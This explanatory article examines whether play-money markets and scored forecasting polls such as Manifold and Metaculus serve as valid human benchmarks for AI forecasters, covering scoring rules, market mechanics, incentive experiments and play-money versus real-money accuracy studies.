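# Whether play-money forecasting platforms are valid benchmarks for AI forecasters

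## What play-money platforms are and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting platforms are websites where many people estimate the chances of future events, such as an election result, a ceasefire or a product launch. Each platform combines its users' estimates into a single probability, called the crowd forecast. Developers of AI forecasting systems use crowd forecasts as benchmarks. They ask the system for a probability on the same question, wait for the outcome, and compare the system's error with the crowd's. Users of many platforms risk little or no money. Manifold users trade with a currency they cannot cash out, and Metaculus users submit probabilities and earn points.

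Claims about how AI compares with these crowds differ. Metaculus says in *Less Noise, More Truth*, a page about its methods, that its crowd forecast consistently beats most human and AI forecasters in tournaments. Servan-Schreiber (2026) writes in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* that AI bots have reached the accuracy of wise human crowds. Both statements can be true because crowds differ a great deal. What it means for an AI to beat the Manifold price or the Metaculus crowd therefore depends on who made the forecasts, what they stood to gain or lose (their stakes), and what the AI had seen before it answered.

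How much the stakes matter is disputed. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, gives the usual case for money, which is that people who can profit from a better estimate will find the facts, and their trades will move the price to reflect them. Servan-Schreiber instead credits the rules that decide whose forecasts count and for how much. Servan-Schreiber runs Hypermind, a play-money market, and so has a business interest in that answer.

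### Four kinds of human comparator

In a play-money market, people trade on events with a currency that has no cash value to them. Manifold gives each new user 1,000 units of its currency, mana. Users buy shares that pay 1 mana if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 0.75 mana implies a 75% chance. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Manifold says the rewards are social prestige and a sense of progression. A trader who loses everything has lost some time, but can start again with daily and weekly bonuses or buy more mana with real money. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022) describes play money as a reputation system in disguise, in which a trader's winnings serve as a measure of skill. Because users can buy mana, their balances would be a poor measure of skill, so Manifold bases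 reputation on trading profits.

For a time, Manifold ran "sweepstakes" with cash prizes. In a March 2025 letter, it told investors that it had shut them down, partly because few people used them and partly because looser regulation favored real-money rivals such as Kalshi. In November 2026, the page for Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* still offered free trading with play money, beside a link to MNX, a separate exchange where people could trade the same thing for real money. Manifold also told investors that a significant fraction of its active users worked at firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the trading company Jane Street. Companies tend to present themselves favorably to investors, but if this claim is roughly right, a Manifold price on an AI question may come from people with professional knowledge and no money at stake.

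Hypermind, by contrast, gives every trader the same endowment and no refills, so a trader who forecasts badly soon has little left to move prices with. The best traders share yearly prizes in proportion to their play-money profits. Hypermind (2026) reports 72,000 euro in prizes over 12 years and 1,141 markets, or about 63 euro per market for all traders combined. It also reports accuracy about equal to that of the large real-money markets.

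On a scored poll, people state probabilities and earn points for accuracy without trading. Metaculus is the largest example in the AI literature, and Good Judgment Open is another. Users don't need a counterparty or a budget, so they can forecast every question on the site. Metaculus publishes a time-weighted median of the standing forecasts as the Community Prediction. It also gives each forecaster a "peer score", which its *Scores FAQ* defines as the average difference between that forecaster's score and everyone else's on the same question, so the peer scores on a question always sum to zero.

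In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, each forecaster's share of the pool is proportional to the square of their total peer score, so a total of 20 earns four times as much as a total of 10. People with negative totals get nothing, and Metaculus no longer pays out prizes under $50. The pools are small. Metaculus announced $5,000 for each of its four-month Cups, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) offered $10,000 and let bots enter. In a student contest that RAND, the policy research organization, ran with Metaculus, the top five finishers won between $615 and $927. Metaculus also awards medals, with gold for the top 1% of a leaderboard, according to its *Medals FAQ*. A bad forecast can lower a person's rank and their chance of a prize, but it can't lose them money.

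Rewards for relative accuracy do not always serve the accuracy of the crowd. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* gives an extreme case.*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021)

 describes a forecaster who opens many puppet accounts on a site such as Good Judgment Open and fills them with bad forecasts, so that the real account looks better by comparison. The forecaster's relative score rises while the crowd forecast gets worse.

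The RAND Forecasting Initiative was a scored poll on geopolitics, technology and policy that ranked people by their error relative to others. It has closed and will add no new questions, but researchers can still study its archive, which lists 3,433 forecasters and 298 scored questions.

People often use "play money" loosely to cover scored polls as well as play-money markets. Metaculus objects to the label "prediction market" because its users don't buy shares or stake anything. This difference affects what the crowd forecast means, because a Manifold trader earns mana only by being more accurate than the current price and has to choose where to spend a limited balance, while a Metaculus user gains by stating a sincere belief on any question, even if the crowd is already about right.

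In real-money markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders can lose their own money. Someone who buys a share at 75 cents ends up with either a dollar or nothing. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts trading at Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026 at about $142 billion. About $68 billion of that involved parlays, which are combined bets that pay only if every part comes true. Kalshi said in May that institutional volume had risen 800% in six months (Fortune, 2026). But Hypermind cites estimates that sport makes up 75 to 90% of Kalshi's volume, so the total is a poor guide to how much money is traded on a question about a treaty or a foreign election.

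Paid panels are small groups of people with strong records. Superforecasters are people picked for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, following the Good Judgment Project, an early-2010s research tournament that gave the title to its top 2%. Metaculus chooses its Pro forecasters based on their track records on its platform and hires them out to clients. The pay can be modest. In 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* offered $200 a month for 8 to 10 hours of work, or $20 to $25 an hour, regardless of how the month's forecasts turned out. If such a panel beats an open crowd, selection may explain the result better than pay does.

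### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average, across questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The invented example below shows Brier scores for an AI and a crowd on three questions.

| Question | Outcome | AI forecast | AI's squared error | Crowd forecast | Crowd's squared error |
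|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates in March? | Yes (1) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Will the minister resign by June? | No (0) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Will the bill pass this year? | No (0) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.220** | | **0.147** |

The AI came closer on two of the three questions but still lost, because squaring the errors heavily penalizes a confident mistake. With so few questions, a single event also decided the result. If the bill had passed, the AI would have scored 0.02 and the crowd 0.08. For comparison, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

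Some published figures use a version of the score that adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. On a yes/no question this doubles the score, so answering 50% scores 0.50 instead of 0.25. Hypermind uses the doubled version for much of its analysis and warns readers about it. Comparing a doubled score directly with an ordinary one makes the first forecaster look twice as bad as they are.

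The Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. Scoring rules with this property are "proper". A simpler rule, under which people score the probability they gave to what actually happened, lacks it. Metaculus shows this with a die. For the question whether a roll will be a six, the honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average under the simple rule, while a false answer of 5% earns 0.80.

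Metaculus uses a different proper rule, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which penalizes extreme errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who says 99.9% and is wrong gets −6.9, compared with −4.6 for saying 99%. The Brier scores for those two mistakes are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.980. An AI that is occasionally certain and wrong can therefore beat a crowd on Brier score but lose to it on log score.

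### Calibration and accuracy

Platforms often advertise their calibration, which is how closely their probabilities match how often events happen. Metaculus, for instance, reports that events it puts at 70% happen roughly 70% of the time. Calibration is desirable, but a well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In Decker's sports example, someone who gives every team a 50% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated, because each game has one winner and one loser (leaving draws aside), but tells the reader nothing about any game. A forecaster who names the winner with full certainty and is wrong about 1% of games is slightly worse calibrated but far more useful.

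A standard decomposition shows where the difference lies. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, and the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events in that group happened. Resolution measures how far the rates in each group differ from the overall rate, which shows how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It equals b(1 − b), where b is the share of events that happened, and it peaks at 0.25 when outcomes are evenly split. In Decker's example, the 50% forecaster has a calibration error and a resolution of 0, and scores 0.25. The near-certain forecaster has a calibration error of 0.0001 and a resolution of 0.2401, and scores 0.01.

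Hypermind examined 347,373 Kalshi markets at the midpoint of their lives and found 88% of them priced between 45 and 50%. Most of these were short recurring contracts that resemble coin flips. The markets in that range had an average price of 47.5%, and 45.8% of them came true. Kalshi's other markets were even better calibrated, so including the coin flips did not make its overall calibration look better. But a calibration figure based mostly on such contracts gives an AI developer almost no idea how hard it would be to beat Kalshi's prices on a contested question.

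### Three roles of a platform in an AI benchmark

A benchmark is valid when its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. An AI benchmark can take questions from a forecasting platform, compare the model's forecasts with the platform's, or give the model information from the platform. Validity requires something different for each use, and one benchmark can use the same platform in all three ways.

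A benchmark can use a platform only for its questions and outcomes, without using the crowd forecast in scoring. Such a benchmark is valid if the answers were unknown when the AI made its forecasts, the criteria were clear, the questions were resolved correctly, and the mix of questions suits the claim being made. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark with a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions, uses only events whose outcome is unknown at the time of submission, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. Whether users play for money matters little for this purpose, but who resolves the questions matters more. On Manifold, a market's creator normally decides the outcome, and moderators step in only in exceptional cases. The creator may use personal judgment, even on whether they enjoyed something, so an AI can lose points on such a question without having misjudged anything about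 the world.

A forecaster's score depends on the mix of questions as well as on skill. Of Hypermind's yes/no markets, 62% resolved "no", so a forecaster who always answered "no" with certainty would have scored about 0.38 on the ordinary Brier scale, worse than answering 50% every time. On a set where 90% resolve "no", the same strategy scores 0.10 without any skill, though on other questions that score could reflect great skill.

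When the platform serves as a rival, researchers compare the AI's error with the crowd's error on the same questions at the same moment. A win supports only the claim that the AI was more accurate than this crowd on these questions. To claim that AI forecasts better than people, researchers also need evidence that the crowd was close to the best that people can do. A crowd can be hard to beat because its members' errors partly cancel, and Metaculus points out that its median is more accurate than most of the individuals who contribute to it. But some crowd forecasts may be easy to beat. Anyone can open a Manifold market, and where little mana backs the price, one person's bet can shift it a long way. Two Manifold prices may therefore differ as much in quality as a single guess and a well-informed consensus. The choice between play money and real money bears most directly on validity when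 the platform is a rival, because the argument for real money is about how good the price is.

Some tests give the AI the platform's crowd forecast, here called the shown price, along with the question. An AI that simply repeats the shown price will match the crowd exactly, and in the table above would score 0.147 without knowing anything about central banks or ministers. Metaculus acknowledges that its human users could likewise get decent scores by copying the Community Prediction, so it hides that prediction at the start of many tournament questions. When the AI sees the price, a valid test measures what the AI adds, so its score should be compared with the price's own score. If the AI scores 0.140 and the shown price scores 0.147, the result supports a claim of a 0.007 improvement, whereas the same 0.140 from an AI that never saw the price would be evidence of independent skill.

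A more accurate crowd therefore has opposite effects in the last two roles. It is harder for an AI to beat as a rival, but it raises the score of any AI that can use the market price.

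## How stakes affect effort and influence over the price

The case for real money depends on three conditions. The reward must be large enough to justify research, the research must produce a better estimate, and the people who have that estimate must be able to move the price.

### How a reward becomes information

Manifold builds its pricing on the constant product rule, under which traders buy shares from a common pool. Suppose the pool holds 100 YES shares, which pay 1 mana if the event happens, and 100 NO shares, which pay 1 mana if it does not. The price of a YES share is

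price = NO reserve ÷ (YES reserve + NO reserve),

which gives 50% at the start. The rule keeps the product of the two reserves constant, here at 100 × 100 = 10,000.

A trader who believes the true chance is 70% spends 52.75 mana on YES. The market converts each mana into one YES share and one NO share, a pair that always pays 1 mana, and adds both to the pool. This raises each reserve to 152.75. The market then gives the trader 87.3 YES shares, which lowers the YES reserve to 65.47 and brings the product of the two reserves back to 10,000. The price is now the NO reserve divided by the total, 152.75 ÷ 218.22, or 70%. The trader stops there because the next share would cost more than the 0.70 mana they think it is worth.

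A trader who spends 52.75 mana on 87.3 shares pays about 0.60 mana per share. If each share pays out 1 mana and the trader believes they have a 70% chance of winning, their expected gain is 0.7 × 87.3 − 52.75, or about 8.4 mana. By their own estimate, they also have a 30% chance of losing the whole 52.75.

This trader already had an opinion. Now take one who agrees with the 50% price but expects an evening of reading to shift their estimate to either 70% or 30%, with equal chances. Either answer leads to a trade with an expected gain of 8.3 mana, since buying NO at 30% mirrors buying YES at 70%. The evening's reading is therefore worth 8.3 mana to them before they open the first document. In general, if the pool starts with L shares of each kind and the trader ends up believing q, the expected gain is

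L × (1 − 2√(q(1 − q))).

The gain is proportional to the size of the pool. The table compares the 100-share pool with a dollar pool a thousand times larger.

| Trader's estimate (price starts at 50%) | Mana spent | Expected gain in mana | Expected gain in the dollar pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10.6 | 0.5 | $501 |
| 60% | 22.5 | 2.0 | $2,020 |
| 70% | 52.8 | 8.3 | $8,348 |
| 90% | 200.0 | 40.0 | $40,000 |

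An expected gain of $8,348 could pay for several days of professional research. The same research would earn 8.3 mana on the small pool, less than 1% of the balance Manifold gives a new user. Someone who does it anyway must enjoy the question or care about their reputation. Small errors tend to survive in any market. In the table, an error of 20 percentage points is worth about 17 times as much to a trader as an error of 5 points, so traders may research large errors and still leave small ones uncorrected.

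Moving the larger pool's price to 70% also takes more capital, $52,753. A trader with $10,000 can push it no higher than about 55%, however good their evidence.

In the example, the informed trader's gain comes from whoever stocked the pool. On Kalshi and Polymarket, it comes from other traders, because traders post offers to one another. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on YES in markets that mostly settle NO. The resulting profits help market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, absorb their losses to better-informed traders. Poorly judged bets can therefore help a real-money market by increasing the reward for being right. An analysis covered in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* found that more than half of accounts lost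 money on those elections, which suggests that such bets are common.

### Whether pay improves judgment

The example assumes that research produces a better estimate, but experiments on pay give mixed support for that assumption. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments in which people performed tasks for no reward, a low reward or a high reward based on their performance. The most common result was no effect on average performance, though higher pay often improved performance on judgment tasks where trying harder helps. Higher pay also usually reduced the variation in results.

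Camerer and Hogarth explain this pattern by treating effort as labor and knowledge and skill as capital. Extra effort helps little when people lack the right knowledge or skill, and some tasks leave little room for it to help. They found that differences in skill and in the demands of the task mattered about as much as incentives, and they found no replicated study in which higher pay alone eliminated violations of rationality.

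One objection is that laboratory payments are usually small. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. The students faced four kinds of problem that people often get wrong. Two of these test for errors that matter directly to forecasting, base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is in general) and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it). Some students received no performance pay, some could earn normal laboratory rates, and some could earn 100 times as much, which was more than a month's income.

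Very high stakes raised response times by 40%, so the students worked harder, but their answers improved slightly or not at all, and the biases remained. The experts the researchers surveyed had predicted a larger improvement.

These results weaken the claim that money makes a given person think better. They are weaker evidence about whether money makes a market more accurate, for two reasons. First, a student with a reasoning puzzle can only think longer, but a trader can also read a court filing, call an expert or build a model of past elections, so forecasting may be one of the tasks where more effort improves performance. Second, experimenters assign people to pay levels, but people choose whether to trade in a market. Money could therefore make a market more accurate by attracting skilled forecasters and driving poor ones away, even if nobody's judgment improves.

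The reduction in variation that Camerer and Hogarth found matters less for a crowd than for an individual, because averaging already cancels much of the independent error. But their review also found that people take more risks when the stakes are hypothetical, so some play-money traders may place long-shot bets for fun. How much this harms the price depends on how much influence those traders have over it.

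### Who moves the price

In a simple model of a market, each trader sizes their bets to maximize the expected logarithm of their balance, a standard rule for cautious long-run betting. The price then settles at the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their balances.

Ann and Ben each start with 1,000 units. Ann puts the chance of an event at 80% and Ben puts it at 40%, so the price is 60%. When the event happens, each balance is multiplied by its owner's probability divided by the price. Ann now has 1,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1,333 units and Ben has 667. On the next question, Ann says 70% and Ben says 40%. The price would be 55% if their balances were equal, but it is 60% because Ann's balance is now twice Ben's.

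If Ben can deposit another 2,000, his balance rises to 2,667 and the price falls to 50%, even though his record is no better than before. Servan-Schreiber argues for equal endowments for this reason. When everyone starts with the same amount, people can gain influence only by being right repeatedly, whereas in a real-money market the traders with enough money to move prices may not be the best informed. Hypermind comes close to equal endowments, while Manifold falls between that design and a real-money market because it sells mana.

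Equal endowments also have drawbacks. After one question, a balance reflects luck as much as skill. If the true chance of the first event was 50%, Ben's estimate was closer than Ann's, yet Ann gained influence. A newcomer with excellent evidence also has to start with a small balance. In a real-money market, that newcomer can deposit a large sum and move the price the same day, but so can anyone else who thinks Ben is wrong. Whether deposits help or harm accuracy therefore depends on whether well-informed people get capital quickly.

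Trading on Polymarket is concentrated in a small share of wallets, the addresses from which people trade. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) examined about 1.14 billion trade records from 3.1 million wallets and found that the top 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of the money traded. In the market on the winner of the 2024 US presidential election, the smallest 5% of buyers in September spent at most $1.09 each, while the largest 5% spent at least $2,787 each. One person can own several wallets, so trading may be even more concentrated among people.

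Hosseinzadeh and colleagues found that large buyers of Trump shares and large buyers of Harris shares later spread their money across other topics in fairly similar ways, while small buyers on the two sides differed more. This is consistent with big traders letting politics affect their other bets less, but neither this pattern nor the amount traded shows who forecast more accurately. Only three wallets were among both the 100 that traded the most money and the 100 that traded in the most events.

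Roberto Gomez-Cram of London Business School led a study of who makes prices accurate, covering 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion in trading from 2023 to 2025. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram credits Polymarket's accuracy to an informed minority of about 3% of accounts. This minority reacted to news immediately, and its trades predicted later prices and final outcomes. The majority produced most of the trading volume without improving accuracy, and their losses paid for the minority's profits.

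*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes how the researchers separated skill from luck. They randomized whether each account bought or sold, treating all its trades on one event as a group, and kept the events, sizes, prices and timing of the trades the same. They repeated this 10,000 times per account and compared the account's real profit with the simulated profits.

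| Group | Share of accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% | Profit too high for chance to explain easily |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% | Profit that chance could explain |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% | Loss that chance could explain |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% | Loss too large for chance to explain easily |
| Market makers | 0.1% | Earned money by offering trades to others |

The 3.14% figure is weak evidence by itself, because the test's 5% threshold would label up to about 5% of pure guessers as skilled. When the researchers classified accounts on one set of events and tested them on another, 44% of the skilled accounts kept the label. This is better evidence, because chance would produce a far lower percentage. But the researchers split the events at random, so the result does not show that an account skilled in one year stays skilled in the next.

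Akey, Grégoire and colleagues are more doubtful that traders' performance persists. In 588 million Polymarket trades, they found only modest persistence from month to month, perhaps because of which accounts stayed in the sample. They also found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits.

Gomez-Cram's results partly support both sides of the dispute over money. Real money attracted a group whose trades carried information, and it gave them a reason to act fast. But Nechepurenko reports that skilled winners and market makers together took only a little over 30% of the gains. Lucky winners took most of the rest. If traders keep their winnings on the platform, much of the resulting influence over the price goes to accounts that may have won by chance.

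The results are also weak evidence about any one topic. Sports made up 42% of the markets and 35% of the volume, and crypto made up another 37% of the markets. A skilled account may belong to someone who reads basketball injury reports quickly, which would not make the price in a treaty market harder for an AI to beat. Nechepurenko, who has developed a separate method for detecting informed trading, argues that the skill figures should be broken down by category. The researchers had not released their account classifications or code when Nechepurenko wrote in May 2026.

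Real money can also attract traders with information that public research would not find. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $409,881 on 13 Polymarket trades. The skill test misses people who trade on a single event, so Gomez-Cram and co-authors searched separately for accounts that opened within a week of an event, traded only on that event, made at least $1,000 and then stopped trading. They found 1,950, though some may have belonged to curious newcomers. The direction of these accounts' bets predicted outcomes, but their trading volume did not significantly reduce pricing errors. An AI that uses only public sources could be less accurate than a price that reflects secret information, even if it judges the public evidence as well as the traders do.

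Money alone doesn't determine which venue's prices move first. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) compared nine betting platforms during the 2024 US presidential election. Polymarket and Betfair, where customers trade with one another, accounted for nearly 85% of price discovery, by a standard measure of which prices incorporate news first. Sportsbooks, where the bookmaker sets the odds, followed.

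### Distortions in real-money prices

A trader with good information and plenty of capital may still leave a wrong price alone if correcting it ties up money for too long. If savings earn 5% a year, a share certain to pay $1 in a year is worth at most about 95 cents today. If the payment instead depends on an event with a true chance of 75%, a YES share is worth at most 71.4 cents and a NO share at most 23.8 cents. Traders therefore have no reason to buy either one while the YES price is between 71.4 and 76.2 cents. Fees widen that range, and the platform would narrow it by paying interest on open positions.

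Play money has a version of this problem. Mana invested in a question that closes in 2030 can't be used to trade on one that closes next week, so a trader with a limited balance may prefer the shorter question.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a pattern that locked-up capital could partly explain. Le analyzed 292 million trades on 327,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts and estimated how far prices were from the actual frequency of events. The method fits a slope, b, that converts a price p into a corrected probability:

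corrected probability = pᵇ ÷ (pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ).

A slope of 1 means prices need no adjustment toward or away from 50%. A higher slope means prices are too close to 50%, and a lower one means they are too extreme. Across topics and trade sizes on Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed and 1.32 more than a month before it closed. The next table applies Le's slopes to a Kalshi price of 70 cents.

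| Topic | Corrected probability, 3 to 6 hours before close | Corrected probability, over a month before close |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 75% | 81% |
| Sports | 68% | 81% |
| Crypto | 71% | 76% |
| Finance | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 65% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 70% | 69% |

Le did not test whether locked-up capital causes the long-range pattern, and forgone interest seems too small to explain all of it. At 5% a year, one month's interest is about 0.4%, while buying a share worth 75 cents for 70 cents has an expected return of 7%. Risk aversion may matter more, or traders may not know that the price is wrong.

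Price bias also varies widely by topic. Political prices were too close to 50% at nearly every horizon on Kalshi, and Le found the same tendency on Polymarket. Weather prices were too extreme in a market's last two days, which Le attributes to traders overreacting to forecasts. An AI developer could exploit such patterns without knowing anything about the event. For example, a system that moved political prices further from 50% might beat the market on Brier score if the bias continued.

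The slope differed clearly by trade size only in Kalshi's political markets, where it was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single-contract trades. Le suggests that confident partisans place large opposing bets that hold the price near the middle. On Polymarket the difference was small enough to be chance. Large trades in Kalshi's political markets took place at worse prices, but this does not show that large traders had worse judgment, because Le could not identify the traders and each trade had both a buyer and a seller, one of whom got the better side of a bad price.

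### Distortions from points and prizes

Forecasters stake nothing in scored polls, so no capital is locked up. Problems arise when the forecasts that earn a good score aren't the ones that give the crowd useful information.

If a platform ranks people by their average Brier score, a good forecaster does better by skipping hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* shows that a forecaster whose average is 0.09 should avoid every question with a true chance between 10% and 90%, even when they know that chance exactly, because an honest and correct forecast of q has an expected score of q(1 − q). A forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen their average whatever happened, since even the better outcome adds a squared error above 0.09. The best forecasters are then missing from the crowd on the most uncertain questions.

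Ranking forecasters by their average advantage over the crowd can also discourage them from answering questions where the crowd is nearly right. If the crowd's forecast is 5% and a forecaster knows the event will not happen, a forecast of 0% improves on the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. A strong forecaster whose average advantage is larger than that would lower their average by answering. Ranking by total advantage removes this problem because every small gain adds to the total. Metaculus tournaments use totals of this kind.

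Prizes for the top few places reward risk-taking. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen) simulated a tournament with only five questions, in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 others under Metaculus's scoring rule of the time. With honest forecasts, the perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time, modestly above the 9.7% expected if all 31 entrants had equal chances. Distorting one forecast raised the chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The benefit of distorting a single forecast shrank considerably in tournaments with more than about 10 questions.

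Metaculus's newer prize formula, which squares each forecaster's total score, also rewards some risk-taking. An even chance of scoring 0 or 20 gives the same average score as a certain 10, but the average squared score is 200 instead of 100. In a large field where one person barely changes the pool, the gamble roughly doubles the expected prize. A forecaster who cares about the money therefore has some reason to state more extreme probabilities than they believe, although each exaggeration lowers their expected score.

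Timing can distort scores much more. In 2021, Good Judgment Open and related sites averaged a forecaster's daily errors over the time a question was open and gave full credit for participation even if the question closed early. Sempere and Lawsen considered an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, on a question that would otherwise stay open for a year and resolve "no". If the event happens, a high early forecast earns an excellent score because the question closes within those two weeks. If it doesn't, the early error is averaged over the whole year and has little effect. The best opening forecast under this rule is 74%, although the honest one is 10%.

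Sempere and Lawsen cite a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. The crowd's early forecast looked too high, as the rule would encourage, although one example can't establish that the rule was responsible. Still, an AI that gave honest early probabilities on such questions could beat the crowd partly because the crowd wasn't trying to do the same.

A delay can matter even without an averaging rule. One top forecaster on CSET-Foretell, a scored poll, expected to earn many points if a question about antitrust suits against technology companies resolved "yes". They said a "no" would take years, and by then they probably would no longer care about their score. Points that arrive in five years may motivate people as little as a small profit on money tied up for that long.

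Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. The organizers of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize pool began requiring at least three comments per participant after receiving few forecasts in the first round. One top-10 Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because it was better for them not to share. A forecaster who doesn't share still contributes to the crowd's median, but others cannot use that forecaster's evidence to improve their own forecasts.

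## Play-money and real-money markets compared on accuracy

The most direct test of whether money makes a crowd more accurate is to compare the errors of play-money and real-money markets on the same events. Researchers have done this since 2003, mostly with sports and films, and their results differ. The reasons for the differences matter for AI benchmarks, because play-money prices that are as accurate as real-money prices on football may be much less accurate on politics or technology.

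### One football season

The first test of play-money markets against real-money ones began as a bet. In 2003, the economist Justin Wolfers was among those arguing that forecasting markets needed real money. Servan-Schreiber, who then ran the play-money market NewsFutures, bet that play money would do as well.

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared the play-money exchange NewsFutures with the real-money exchange TradeSports on 208 National Football League games. Both sites sold the same contract, worth 100 if a team won and 0 if it lost. The comparison used the last price before noon on game day, usually several hours before the start. About 100 people traded each game on NewsFutures, while TradeSports customers traded an average of $7,530 per contract. The richest NewsFutures players could bid their play money for prizes worth a few hundred dollars,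 so the site did offer a small material reward.

The two markets were almost equally accurate, with results that convert to Brier scores of 0.2189 for NewsFutures and 0.2190 for TradeSports. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 individuals, and NewsFutures finished the season 6th and TradeSports 8th. After 14 weeks, the markets were 11th and 12th, and the simple average of the contestants' forecasts was 39th.

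A tie can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that the test was too weak to separate them. To tell which, it helps to look at how much their scores differ from one question to the next. If one market's price is a, the other's is b and the outcome is y, the difference between their squared errors is

(a − y)² − (b − y)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2y).

The difference between two markets' squared errors on a game equals the gap between their prices times the sum of their errors, so it is small when the prices are close. In the football study, the prices were 3.4 percentage points apart on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the typical (root-mean-square) gap was 4.4 points. A typical error was 47 points, so the two errors sum to about 0.94. Multiplying 0.044 by 0.94 gives a standard deviation of about 0.04 per game. Over 208 games, the 95% margin of error for the average difference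 is about 0.006. The season is therefore good evidence that neither market was much better than the other at forecasting football.

The prices were also too close for the football games to show much about whether real money improves accuracy. Even if TradeSports had given exactly the right probability for every game, the expected squared error on NewsFutures would have been higher only by the average squared gap between the prices, 0.044² or about 0.002. Detecting a difference that small would take about 3,500 games, or more than a dozen seasons.

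Servan-Schreiber and Wolfers disagreed about the role of money before the study, but they and their co-authors agreed on the limits of the result. Newspapers, television and large betting markets already examine every team, so traders on either site have little left to discover and mainly weigh opinions that are already public. The researchers argued, however, that the gaps between the two sites' prices showed that the crowds were not simply copying bookmakers' odds.

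Football prices are still similar across different kinds of venue. Cotti (2026), in *Prediction Markets vs. Sportsbooks*, compared Kalshi with the bookmaker DraftKings on 285 games from the 2025–26 season and found only a small, marginally significant advantage for Kalshi. An AI developer who wanted a human benchmark for football could probably use any of these prices and reach the same conclusion.

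### Where real money did better

Rosenbloom and Notz soon extended the comparison to other subjects. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008) reports that Rosenbloom and Notz found no significant difference in accuracy between play-money and real-money markets for baseball, basketball and hockey. But real-money markets were significantly more accurate about whether the Dow Jones Industrial Average would rise or fall on a given day, and about a small set of other events that included tennis, golf and politics.

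Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that public betting odds explain the pattern. Bookmakers publish odds on team sports, so traders in a play-money market can start from a good forecast. On other subjects, well-informed people have a reason to take their knowledge to a market that pays for it. But bookmakers also publish odds on tennis and golf, and stock index futures give a public guide to the Dow. Real-money traders may also have updated prices faster. On a question that resolves the same day, a price that is a few hours old can be badly wrong, and people with money at stake have more reason to keep it current.

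They also suggested that people who lose real money eventually leave, while people who lose play money stay and keep influencing the price. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had argued almost the opposite, that influence in a play-money market should pass to the best traders over time.

Which argument applies depends on the market's details. NewsFutures gave more play money to anyone whose balance fell below a certain level, so losing traders stayed. But some of its skilled traders had built up balances 20,000 times the starting allowance, which made the top-ups negligible by comparison.

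Gruca and colleagues tested the claim that a play-money crowd's forecasts become more accurate as wealth moves to its best traders. They used the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market where a film's share price is the crowd's estimate of its box-office takings in millions of dollars. For 568 films released from 1999 to 2002, they measured the gap between the forecast and actual takings for the opening weekend, as a percentage of the average of the two. Accuracy showed no lasting improvement, as the mean error fell from 37% in 1999 to 30% in 2000, then rose to 33% in 2001 and 36% in 2002. Over roughly the same period, the number of registered traders grew from 350,000 to more than a million. The researchers suggest that inexperienced newcomers made trading more profitable for skilled players but also made it harder for them to correct the price.

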